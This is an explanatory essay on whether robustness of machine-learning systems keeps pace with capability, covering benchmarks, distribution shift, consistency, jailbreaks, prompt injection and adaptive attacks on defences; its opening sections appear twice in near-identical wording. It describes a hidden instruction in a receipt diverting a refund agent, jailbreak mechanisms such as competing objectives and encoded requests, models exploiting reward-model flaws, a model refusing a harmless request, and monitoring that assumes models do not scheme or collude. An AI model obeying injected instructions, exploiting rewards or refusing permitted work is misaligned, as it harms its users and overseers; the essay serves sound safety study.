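# Does robustness keep pace with capability in machine learning?

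## What is being compared: capability, robustness and reliability

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way, including programs that label photographs, programs that play board games, and language models, which read and write text. Developers turn language models into agents by giving them tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system, and letting them carry out a job over many steps. All of these systems have become far better at their tasks over the past decade. Whether they have also become harder to break, mislead or misuse depends a good deal on what one measures.

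*Capability* here means how well a system does tasks under ordinary conditions. *Robustness* means how far it keeps behaving as intended when its inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or on purpose. *Reliability* means how consistently and predictably it performs with no adversary present. The field uses these terms more loosely, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about robustness without disagreeing about the facts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one part of reliability and leaves attackers out of its measurements, while *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) uses the word only for resistance to attackers.

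### How researchers score capability

Researchers usually test models on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. A model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. Because the score is an average, a misplaced comma and a deleted database each count as one failure, and the score can't be used to predict which tasks the model will fail next time.

Benchmarks also wear out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most of them saturate within years or even months, after which every good model scores near the top and the test no longer separates them. A test that is far too hard has the same defect at the other end. Their remedy is to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale, with a formula adapted from educational testing:

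$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* (the slope) sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can rank two models that were never scored on the same benchmark.

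The research group Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The earlier kind of model had been gaining about 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, above both the previous high of 169 and the earlier trend.

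How much a model's score rises with a 14-point gain, about a year of progress at the current pace, depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a steep slope. About 13 points take a model from an expected score of 20% to 80%, so a year of progress nearly saturates the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a shallow slope, and the same increase in score takes about 35 points, or two and a half years.

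The index expresses capability as a single number for convenience, but Ho and colleagues say plainly that capability is not really one-dimensional. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which then scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A top score on the index also doesn't establish how good a model is at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index is still good enough for this comparison, since capability has been rising quickly by any measure in common use. Robustness is the harder side to assess.

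### Four things people call robustness

An online shop might hand its customer-service inbox to an AI agent that can read messages and attachments, look up orders and issue refunds. If the agent correctly handles 90% of a test set of last year's enquiries, that figure is its capability at this job.

Now the shop starts selling furniture. Customers write about missing bolts and cracked table legs, in longer messages with photographs, and the agent handles only 75% of these correctly. The enquiries now differ from the ones it learned from, which researchers call a *distribution shift*, though nobody is attacking the agent. Smaller shifts happen all the time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They score this robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under ordinary ones, capped at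 1. The shop's agent gets 75/90, or 0.83. A newer agent with 95% on ordinary enquiries and 78% on furniture would answer more furniture customers correctly but have a slightly lower ratio, 0.82. Whether it is more robust than the old one depends on whether one cares about accuracy under the changed conditions or about the drop from ordinary ones.

A second customer is a fraudster. He files a return and attaches a receipt in which he has hidden an instruction to refund a different, more expensive order. If the agent obeys, it has followed a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. *Adversarial robustness* is resistance to this and to any other input that someone has chosen to make the system fail. Such inputs hardly ever occur by accident, so the 90% on ordinary mail is poor evidence of how the agent would handle them.

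Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. If a customer sends the same refund request five times, an inconsistent agent might approve it three times and refuse it twice. Two agents can both score 90% even though one handles nine kinds of enquiry perfectly and always fails on the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of success on every enquiry. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task many times, finding the success rate *p* on that task, and averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. The result is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. The shop can avoid all of the first agent's failures by sending the tenth kind of enquiry to a human, but it can't do this with the second agent because any enquiry might fail. It would help if the second agent's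 stated confidence fell when it was about to be wrong, so measures of reliability usually include *calibration*, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right.

Finally, someone with no interest in the shop opens the chat window and asks for help writing malicious software. The developer of the underlying language model has trained it to refuse such requests, and may also filter its inputs and outputs. These measures against misuse are *safeguards*. An input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse is a *jailbreak*, and one that works on most harmful requests in a domain is a *universal jailbreak*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses much the same terms. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse because both are texts that get a model to do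 what it should not. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm falls on outsiders, whereas in a prompt injection a third party, who may never speak to the agent directly, attacks the user or, in this example, the shop.

There is no strong reason for these four properties to change together. Training on furniture enquiries would close the gap in the new department but would not help with the doctored receipt. A filter for malware requests does not affect whether the same customer gets the same answer twice.

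### Average case, worst case and attack success

Capability scores, accuracy under distribution shift and consistency all describe the *average case*, or how a system usually does on tasks drawn from some pool. Security concerns the *worst case*, the most damaging input that somebody can find. The two can be very different. Suppose a certain phrasing makes an AI agent issue a refund without checking the order. Ordinary customers might happen to use it in one refund request in 10,000, but a fraudster who discovers it can use it every time and share it with others.

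Nobody can search every possible input to a language model, so testers run attacks and measure the *attack success rate*, the share that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. This rate depends on who is attacking and with what resources. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, uses a small language model to attack the defended one, allows it ten tries at each harmful behaviour, and counts the behaviour as achieved if any try succeeds. The number of tries greatly affects the result. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40% in ten tries and more than 99% in a hundred. A low rate against a small model with ten tries is therefore weak evidence about how the defence would fare against a skilled person with two days to work. AISI instead records how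 long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a real attacker would care about.

The attack success rate also has to be read alongside the number of harmless requests the model refuses, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. The layered-defence paper makes this point and measures both.

One common way to lower the rate is *adversarial training*, in which developers generate attacks on the model and train it to respond properly to them. This works to the extent that the training attacks resemble later ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that such training stays brittle when the generated examples cover too few attack strategies.

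That weakness is hard to see in a *static* test, which uses attacks chosen before the defence existed. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and adjusts. Nasr and colleagues used considerable resources to adaptively attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but it rose above 90% for most of the 12. The prompt-injection paper of 2026 finds a smaller gap in the same direction. For each of several defences, it recorded the success rates of the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive one. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the static rates averaged 21.7% and the adaptive rates 41.8%, a difference of 20 points. On another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was 11.5 points. To save money, the adaptive tests used a subset of 40 cases known to be vulnerable,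 so I would not treat the rates as typical of ordinary use.

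## What is being compared: capability, robustness and reliability

In machine learning, a program learns how to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way, including programs that label photographs, programs that play board games, and language models, which read and write text. Developers build agents by giving a language model tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system, and letting it carry out a job over many steps. All of these systems have become far better at their tasks over the past decade. Whether they have also become harder to break, mislead or misuse depends a good deal on what one measures.

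*Capability* here means how well a system does tasks under ordinary conditions. *Robustness* means how far it keeps behaving as intended when its inputs or conditions change, whether by chance or on purpose. *Reliability* means how consistently and predictably it performs with no adversary present. The field uses these terms more loosely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one part of reliability and leaves attackers out of its measurements. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) uses "robustness" to mean resistance to attackers. Two papers can therefore agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions about "robustness".

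### How researchers score capability

Models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. A model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. Because this is an average, a misplaced comma and a deleted database each count as one failure, and the score doesn't show which tasks the model will fail next time.

Benchmarks also wear out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that most of them saturate within years or even months, after which every good model scores near the top and the test no longer separates them. A test that is far too hard has the same defect at the other end. Their remedy is to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale, with a formula similar to those used in educational testing:

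$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

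The research group Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this feature had been gaining about 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, above both the previous high of 169 and the earlier trend.

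How much a 14-point gain raises a model's score depends on the test. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a steep slope, a gain of about 13 points raises the expected score from 20% to 80%, so one year of progress at the current pace nearly saturates the benchmark. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallow slope, the same increase in score takes about 35 points, or two and a half years.

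The index reduces capability to a single number for convenience, though Ho and colleagues say capability is not really one-dimensional. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which then scored 166 overall, scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A record score on the index also doesn't establish how good a model is at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index is still good enough for this comparison, since capability is rising quickly. Robustness is harder to measure.

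### Four things people call robustness

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle its customer-service inbox. The agent can read messages and attachments, look up orders and issue refunds. If it correctly handles 90% of a test set of last year's enquiries, its capability at this job is 90%.

Now the shop starts selling furniture. Customers write about missing bolts and cracked table legs, in longer messages with photographs, and the agent handles only 75% of these correctly. It struggles because the enquiries differ from the ones it learned from, not because anyone is attacking it. Researchers call this a *distribution shift*. Smaller changes happen all the time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that copes with "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". They score this sort of robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under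 ordinary ones, capped at 1. The shop's agent gets 75/90, or 0.83. A newer agent with 95% on ordinary enquiries and 78% on furniture would answer more furniture customers correctly but score slightly lower, at 0.82. Whether it is more robust than the old one depends on whether one cares about accuracy on the furniture enquiries or about the drop from ordinary ones.

Another customer, a fraudster, files a return and attaches a receipt containing a hidden instruction to refund a different, more expensive order. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. *Adversarial robustness* is resistance to this and to any other input that someone has chosen to make the system fail. Such inputs rarely occur by accident, so the 90% on ordinary mail is poor evidence of how the agent will handle them.

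An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. An agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice is inconsistent, but average accuracy doesn't measure this. Take two agents that both score 90% on ten equally common kinds of enquiry. The first handles nine kinds perfectly and always fails on the tenth, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every enquiry. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task many times, finding the success rate *p* on that task, and averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks. The result is 1 if every task always comes out the same way and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A shop could prevent all of the first agent's failures by sending the tenth kind of enquiry to a human, but the second agent's failures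 aren't confined to one kind. It would help if the second agent's stated confidence fell when it was about to be wrong, which is why their measures of reliability also include *calibration*, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right.

Finally, someone with no interest in the shop opens the chat window and asks for help with writing malicious software. The developer of the underlying language model has trained it to refuse such requests, and may also filter its inputs and outputs. These measures against misuse are *safeguards*. An input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse is a *jailbreak*, and one that works on most harmful requests in a domain is a *universal jailbreak*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses much the same terms. Jailbreaks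 and prompt injections both get a model to do what it should not, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the harm usually falls on outsiders, while in a prompt injection the user, or here the shop, is the victim of a third party who may never speak to the agent directly.

A system can improve on one of these four properties without improving on the others. Training on furniture enquiries would close the gap in the new department but would not help with the doctored receipt. A filter for malware requests does not affect whether the same customer gets the same answer twice.

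### Average case, worst case and attack success

Capability scores, accuracy under distribution shift and consistency all describe the *average case*, which is how the system usually does on tasks drawn from some pool. Security concerns the *worst case*, the most damaging input that somebody can find. Performance in the two cases can differ greatly. Suppose one refund request in 10,000 uses a phrasing that makes the agent pay out without checking the order. Ordinary customers will trigger this failure 0.01% of the time, but a fraudster who has discovered the phrasing can trigger it every time and share it with others.

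Nobody can search every possible input to a language model, so in practice testers run attacks and count how many work. The *attack success rate* is the share that produce the behaviour the attacker wants, and it depends on the attacker's skill and resources. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, uses a small language model to attack the defended one, allows it ten tries at each harmful behaviour, and counts the behaviour as achieved if any try succeeds. The number of tries greatly affects the result. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40% with ten tries and more than 99% with a hundred. A low rate against a small model with ten tries is therefore weak evidence that the defence would withstand a skilled person who could keep trying for a weekend.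 AISI instead records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to what a real attacker would care about.

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The same paper on layered defence therefore also counts how many harmless requests the defended model refuses.

A common way to lower the rate is *adversarial training*, in which developers generate attacks on the model and train it to respond properly to them. How well this works depends on how closely the training attacks resemble later ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that such training stays brittle when the generated examples cover too few attack strategies.

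That weakness is hard to see in a *static* test, which uses a list of attacks drawn up before the defence went into use. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and adjusts. Nasr and colleagues used considerable resources to make adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero. Under adaptive attack, success rose above 90% for most of the 12. The 2026 paper on prompt injection found a smaller gap in the same direction. It compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%, a difference of 20 points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, the difference was 11.5 points. The comparison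 used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases to save money, so these success rates are probably higher than a random sample would give.

### What "keeping pace" can mean

Suppose the shop's agent replaced an older one. The old agent got 40% of enquiries wrong, and 40% of the attacks in the shop's security test succeeded against it. The new one gets 10% wrong, and 20% of the attacks succeed. Has robustness kept pace with capability?

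If "keeping pace" means only that both scores improve, then robustness kept pace with capability in the shop's case, because errors and successful attacks both fell.

If keeping pace means improving at a similar rate, robustness has not kept pace here. Errors fell by 30 percentage points, to a quarter of their old level, while attack success fell by 20 points, to half. But the verdict can depend on whether change is measured in points or in proportion. With another pair of agents, errors might fall from 10% to 5% and attack success from 80% to 60%. Robustness would then have improved four times as much as capability in percentage points, even though errors halved and attack success fell by only a quarter. Both measures are valid, so a claim about rates is hard to assess until its author says which one it uses.

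"Keeping pace" can also mean that robustness has reached the level the stakes require, regardless of how it has changed over time. A system that gives way to one attack in five may be good enough for a shop that caps refunds at ten euros, but surely not for a shop whose agent can see customers' bank details. Some older industries set such levels explicitly. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The right level for an AI system depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage each one does, so it changes with how the system is used. If the shop trusts the better agent enough to raise the refund limit from ten euros to a thousand, attacks succeed half as often but each success can cost a hundred times as much. A system can also be robust enough for its job without keeping pace in the other senses.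 If one attack in a million had succeeded against both agents, robustness would not have improved, but it might still have been sufficient for the shop.

All of this takes the 20% at face value. If the shop measured it using a list of attacks drawn up for the old agent, and the new agent's developers had trained against that list, it is a static figure. With a gap like the one on Qwen3-4B, the new agent's figure would return to about 40% against an attacker who adapts, and it would be doubtful even that both scores had improved.

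## Why robustness might fall behind, and why it might not

Some researchers argue that robustness will fall behind capability because of the way developers train models, because attackers adapt, because new abilities give attackers more to exploit, and because buyers notice capability sooner than robustness. People who expect the two to rise together have an answer to each point, and some of their best answers come from the same researchers.

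### Training for the usual case

During training, a procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its average error over a large set of examples. For a model $f$ and $n$ examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the aim is a low value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{error}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A developer worried about attacks would want a low value of something else, in which the worst available version of each example replaces the example itself:

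$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \text{error}\big(f(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $A(x_i)$ is the set of inputs that an attacker could substitute for $x_i$, including $x_i$ itself. The second average is at least as high as the first, and it can stay high while the first falls almost to zero. Adversarial training is meant to lower the second average.

In the earlier example, one in 10,000 ordinary refund requests was worded in a way that made the shop's agent pay out without checking the order. Fixing that fault would raise the agent's average score on refund requests by 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone comparing two agents to notice.

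The same reasoning applies to accidents. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out that developers train and test these systems on specific cases, which is a poor way to show that a system can handle everything it will meet. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should recognize a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but a mistake can kill someone, and in 2021 models trained on petabytes of driving data still struggled with such cases. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies have a reason to make their systems partly robust, but little reason to prepare them for events outside anyone's experience.

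All this shows only that ordinary training doesn't guarantee robustness. A model might still become robust as a side effect, much as someone who has learned to drive well in one city can usually drive in another.

### Attackers adapt

Attackers adapt when developers improve a system. A fraudster whose doctored receipt stops working will try a different one, whereas tilted stop signs don't get harder to recognise because a developer has trained on them. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. Adam Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, went further in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), writing that he knew of no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. In his view, every defence had either been broken or had yet to face a serious attempt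 to break it.

He concedes that much the same is true of ordinary software, but ordinary software is harder to attack. Major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let an outsider take them over, but most attackers can no longer find one, whereas exploiting a machine-learning system was, in his words, "often alarmingly easy". It was easy despite much research on defences. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini puts the number of papers on defending image classifiers in the hundreds or thousands. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that the pattern continued with language models.

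Better machine learning doesn't obviously favour defenders, because attackers can use it too. Gleave therefore expects, by default, that the balance between attack and defence will stay the same. He would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but not if attacks invented in the meantime did.

### New abilities, new ways in

Developers train a language model on a large body of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this training.

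Wei and colleagues call one way safety training can fail *competing objectives*. The model has learned to continue text plausibly and to do what users ask, as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would conflict with the first two. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model won't solve this, because the conflict is between the objectives developers train it on.

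The other is *mismatched generalization*. Refusal training is much narrower than the original training, so it leaves out many of the model's abilities. If an attacker puts a harmful request in a form that the model can interpret but hasn't been trained to refuse, it may answer. This weakness can grow with capability, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests, most of them taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. When they put the requests in an unusual written form, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, but mainly because it couldn't read the requests; 91% of its replies were too confused or off-topic to classify.

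Other attacks became less effective on the stronger models. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude so thoroughly against harmful role-play that it also refused a harmless request in the same format. But when Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on each request, at least one worked every time, on all three models. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 was much safer when people asked plainly but no safer against someone prepared to try all 28 attacks.

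They propose *safety-capability parity*, meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that runs on a weaker model will miss any request that the weaker model can't read. They also expected an arms race in which attackers would use models to get past those models' own safeguards, and showed that this was possible by using GPT-4 to help with some of their attacks. The attacks of 2023 are surely out of date, but the weakness behind them may remain. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still reports mismatched generalization, using combinations of attacks that a model can resist individually.

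### What buyers notice

A company can see how well a model writes code by trying it for an afternoon. But it may not learn how well the model resists a determined attacker until one attacks, perhaps after the company has built its business around the model. Competing developers therefore have a reason to prioritize capability over robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

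Anthropic's executives believe that the market mostly rewards safety and reliability. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that "businesses value trust and reliability." Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce said that customers in finance and health care had pressed his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered its model more secure. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school that no business asks for a model that makes more things up. She thought that safety and commercial success had been fully aligned until recently.

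These views come from people with a product to sell, though they also acknowledge limits. Daniela Amodei added that capabilities now develop so quickly that "the tension is about time", since customers want a new model before Anthropic has finished making it safe to release. Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reports that her brother, Dario Amodei, has spoken of intense commercial pressure, which the company's safety work makes harder to manage. The article also reports that Claude won business customers largely by doing better at tasks such as coding, and that most companies would pay extra for even a slight advantage in accuracy.

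Market pressure probably improves some kinds of robustness more than others. A customer notices within weeks if an agent is unreliable. Prompt injections are harder to foresee, but the customer will want protection after the first expensive incident. Jailbreaks mostly hurt outsiders, so the developer needs reasons other than customer demand to prevent them.

### Why better models might be harder to fool

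Many failures under attack look like incompetence. A weak model may follow an instruction written on a receipt, while a better one may understand that a receipt is only a record of purchases. In that case, the same progress that helps the model with honest customers also protects it from fraudsters. Despite his pessimism, Gleave writes that capabilities often do improve robustness and that incompetence is one of the main reasons current systems are vulnerable, so some of this vulnerability may go away as systems understand more.

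*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) collects the usual arguments on both sides. One argument that robustness keeps pace is that a model that resists attack must have better internal representations of the world, which it also needs to handle unfamiliar situations. For self-driving cars, robustness and capability are nearly the same thing, since a car that can't cope with unusual roads isn't a capable driver. Another argument is that no real superintelligence would be fooled by a few altered pixels. Opponents reply that evolution has not rid humans of optical illusions, and that a person can become more resistant to poison without becoming cleverer.

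Some recent statements support the optimists. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A month earlier, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. He concluded that the leading laboratories' efforts to train their models against injection do appear to make such attacks much harder. He still advised against using an agent anywhere that a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since somebody with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

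If 6,000 attempts all failed, and they were independent and equally likely to succeed, one could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.05%. That is impressive protection against the kind of people who made the attempts, but the bound does not apply to an attacker with a better method.

Willison's explanation also differs from the simple version of the optimists' argument, because he credits training aimed specifically at injection, which a model can get without becoming more capable in general. Understanding a request is also not always enough to stop an attack. In the attacks based on competing objectives, GPT-4 interpreted the user's request correctly and still complied with it.

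### Spending capability on defence

Developers can also use capability deliberately, by putting more computing power into defence. Reasoning models allow this after training, because they can spend longer working through a suspicious input before they act. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. Its abstract, quoted by Willison, reports that in many cases the share of successful attacks tended towards zero as the models spent more computation on their answers, though with "important exceptions". Size may also help during training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models learned faster from attacks on them.

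Reward models stand in for human judges and score a language model's answers during training. The language model may find flaws in the reward model and exploit them. In the comments under Gleave's essay, one person argued that this is tolerable as long as people keep checking the answers and correcting the reward model. On this view, poor robustness just means more corrections, and larger models have tended to need fewer. Another commenter replied that whether this works depends on how far each correction generalises. The number of corrections stays manageable if each one fixes a whole class of flaws, but it could grow exponentially if people have to correct most flaws individually. The second commenter added that adversarial training had so far left models very vulnerable to attack.

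AI systems can also guard each other. Anthropic screens users' prompts and Claude's outputs with separate models that look for jailbreaks, as Kahn describes. A developer could in principle use this approach to reach the parity that Wei and colleagues called for, by making the guard as capable as the model it watches, if the developer is willing to pay to run both. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls models' ability to monitor other models perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. He says this monitoring works because models have shown no very significant tendency to scheme or to collude with each other, and he wants researchers to keep checking that this is true.

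Finally, AI can help people find and fix weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2021 that researchers use machine learning to patch insecure code and detect intrusions, but warned that machine learning could also make attacks cheaper, faster and harder to notice. Gleave expects that once much of the economy depends on vulnerable AI systems, spending on their robustness could match the world's current spending on information security, and that automated research will make each dollar more effective.

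Attackers would benefit from automated research too, so defenders can probably pull ahead only if there is a solution that is hard to find but lasts once found. Gleave takes his precedent from cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, mostly because its keys were too short, but its 2001 successor is still in use and experts believe it is secure in practice. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because a cipher has an exact mathematical specification that tells its designers what counts as breaking it. An instruction like "Handle customers' messages as the shop would want" has no such specification, and an attacker can look for weaknesses wherever what the agent learned differs from what the shop meant.

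### Four claims and the data they predict

Ren and colleagues call the verbal arguments on both sides "dubious" because they found that equally plausible ones can turn out right for one measure of robustness and wrong for another. It is more useful to work out what each of four claims predicts. *Coupling* is the claim that robustness rises with capability at roughly the same rate. *Independence* is the claim that the two are unrelated. *Lag* is the claim that robustness rises more slowly than capability, and *trade-off* is the claim that gains in capability lower robustness.

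Suppose the shop has used three agents in turn, and their error rates on ordinary enquiries were 40%, 20% and 10%. If 40% of attacks succeeded against the first agent, the success rates for all three might look like this:

| Claim | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Independence | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Lag | 40% | 34% | 29% |
| Trade-off | 40% | 48% | 57% |

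Coupling and lag are easy to confuse because in both cases each new agent is harder to attack than the last. Researchers often summarise data of this kind with a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by capability with their order by robustness and ignores the size of the differences. For these figures it would be a perfect 1 under either claim. Distinguishing them requires comparing rates of change, as Gleave suggested when he called for scaling laws for robustness, equations that predict how robustness changes as developers use larger models or more data. If robustness improves at a lower rate than capability, the gap will widen. If the rates are equal, the gap may stay constant, and if robustness improves at a higher rate, it will eventually catch up.

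Barak's position combines elements of coupling and lag. He finds that more capable models are also better aligned with what people intend, on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes of greater capability. He lists adversarial robustness among the problems nobody has fully solved. He is partly claiming that the improvement isn't enough, so even the coupling figures in the table wouldn't refute him.

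If robustness is independent of capability, knowing how capable a model is won't help predict how easy it is to attack. The developer's choice of safeguards might be a much better guide. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The weakest model in the selector* takes this view of crafted noise, calling models' vulnerability to it "completely orthogonal to model size or capability". The other person in the discussion replied that an AI with almost any goal has a reason not to let others manipulate it, so a sufficiently capable one should learn to resist. That would link robustness to capability, but only in systems that pursue goals and know that people are trying to manipulate them.

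A trade-off can mean that each new generation of models is easier to attack than the last, as in the table, perhaps because its safety training hasn't kept up with its new abilities. It can also mean that hardening a particular model makes it worse at its ordinary work. Gleave calls this second effect a "robustness tax", and the best-known evidence for it comes from image classifiers. The tax doesn't prevent progress, because a developer could build a system more capable than the job requires and then give up some of that capability for robustness. Robust systems would then reach any given level of performance some years after fragile ones, which would appear as lag in data collected over time.

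The choice of attacks can change which claim the results appear to support. Gleave thinks that, by default, attackers and defenders are likely to improve at the same pace. If so, the shop will get figures close to those for coupling if it tests every agent with the attacks it collected for its first one, and figures close to those for independence if it designs new adaptive attacks for each agent.

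Newer models also tend to get more safety training, so robustness may rise with capability even if capability does nothing to improve it. The cleanest test compares models that differ in size but have had the same safety training, or none. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* finds that without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust. This suggests that at least some of the correlation between capability and robustness in commercial models comes from safety training, which developers could stop doing.

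## Image classifiers: better on unfamiliar photographs, still open to small crafted changes

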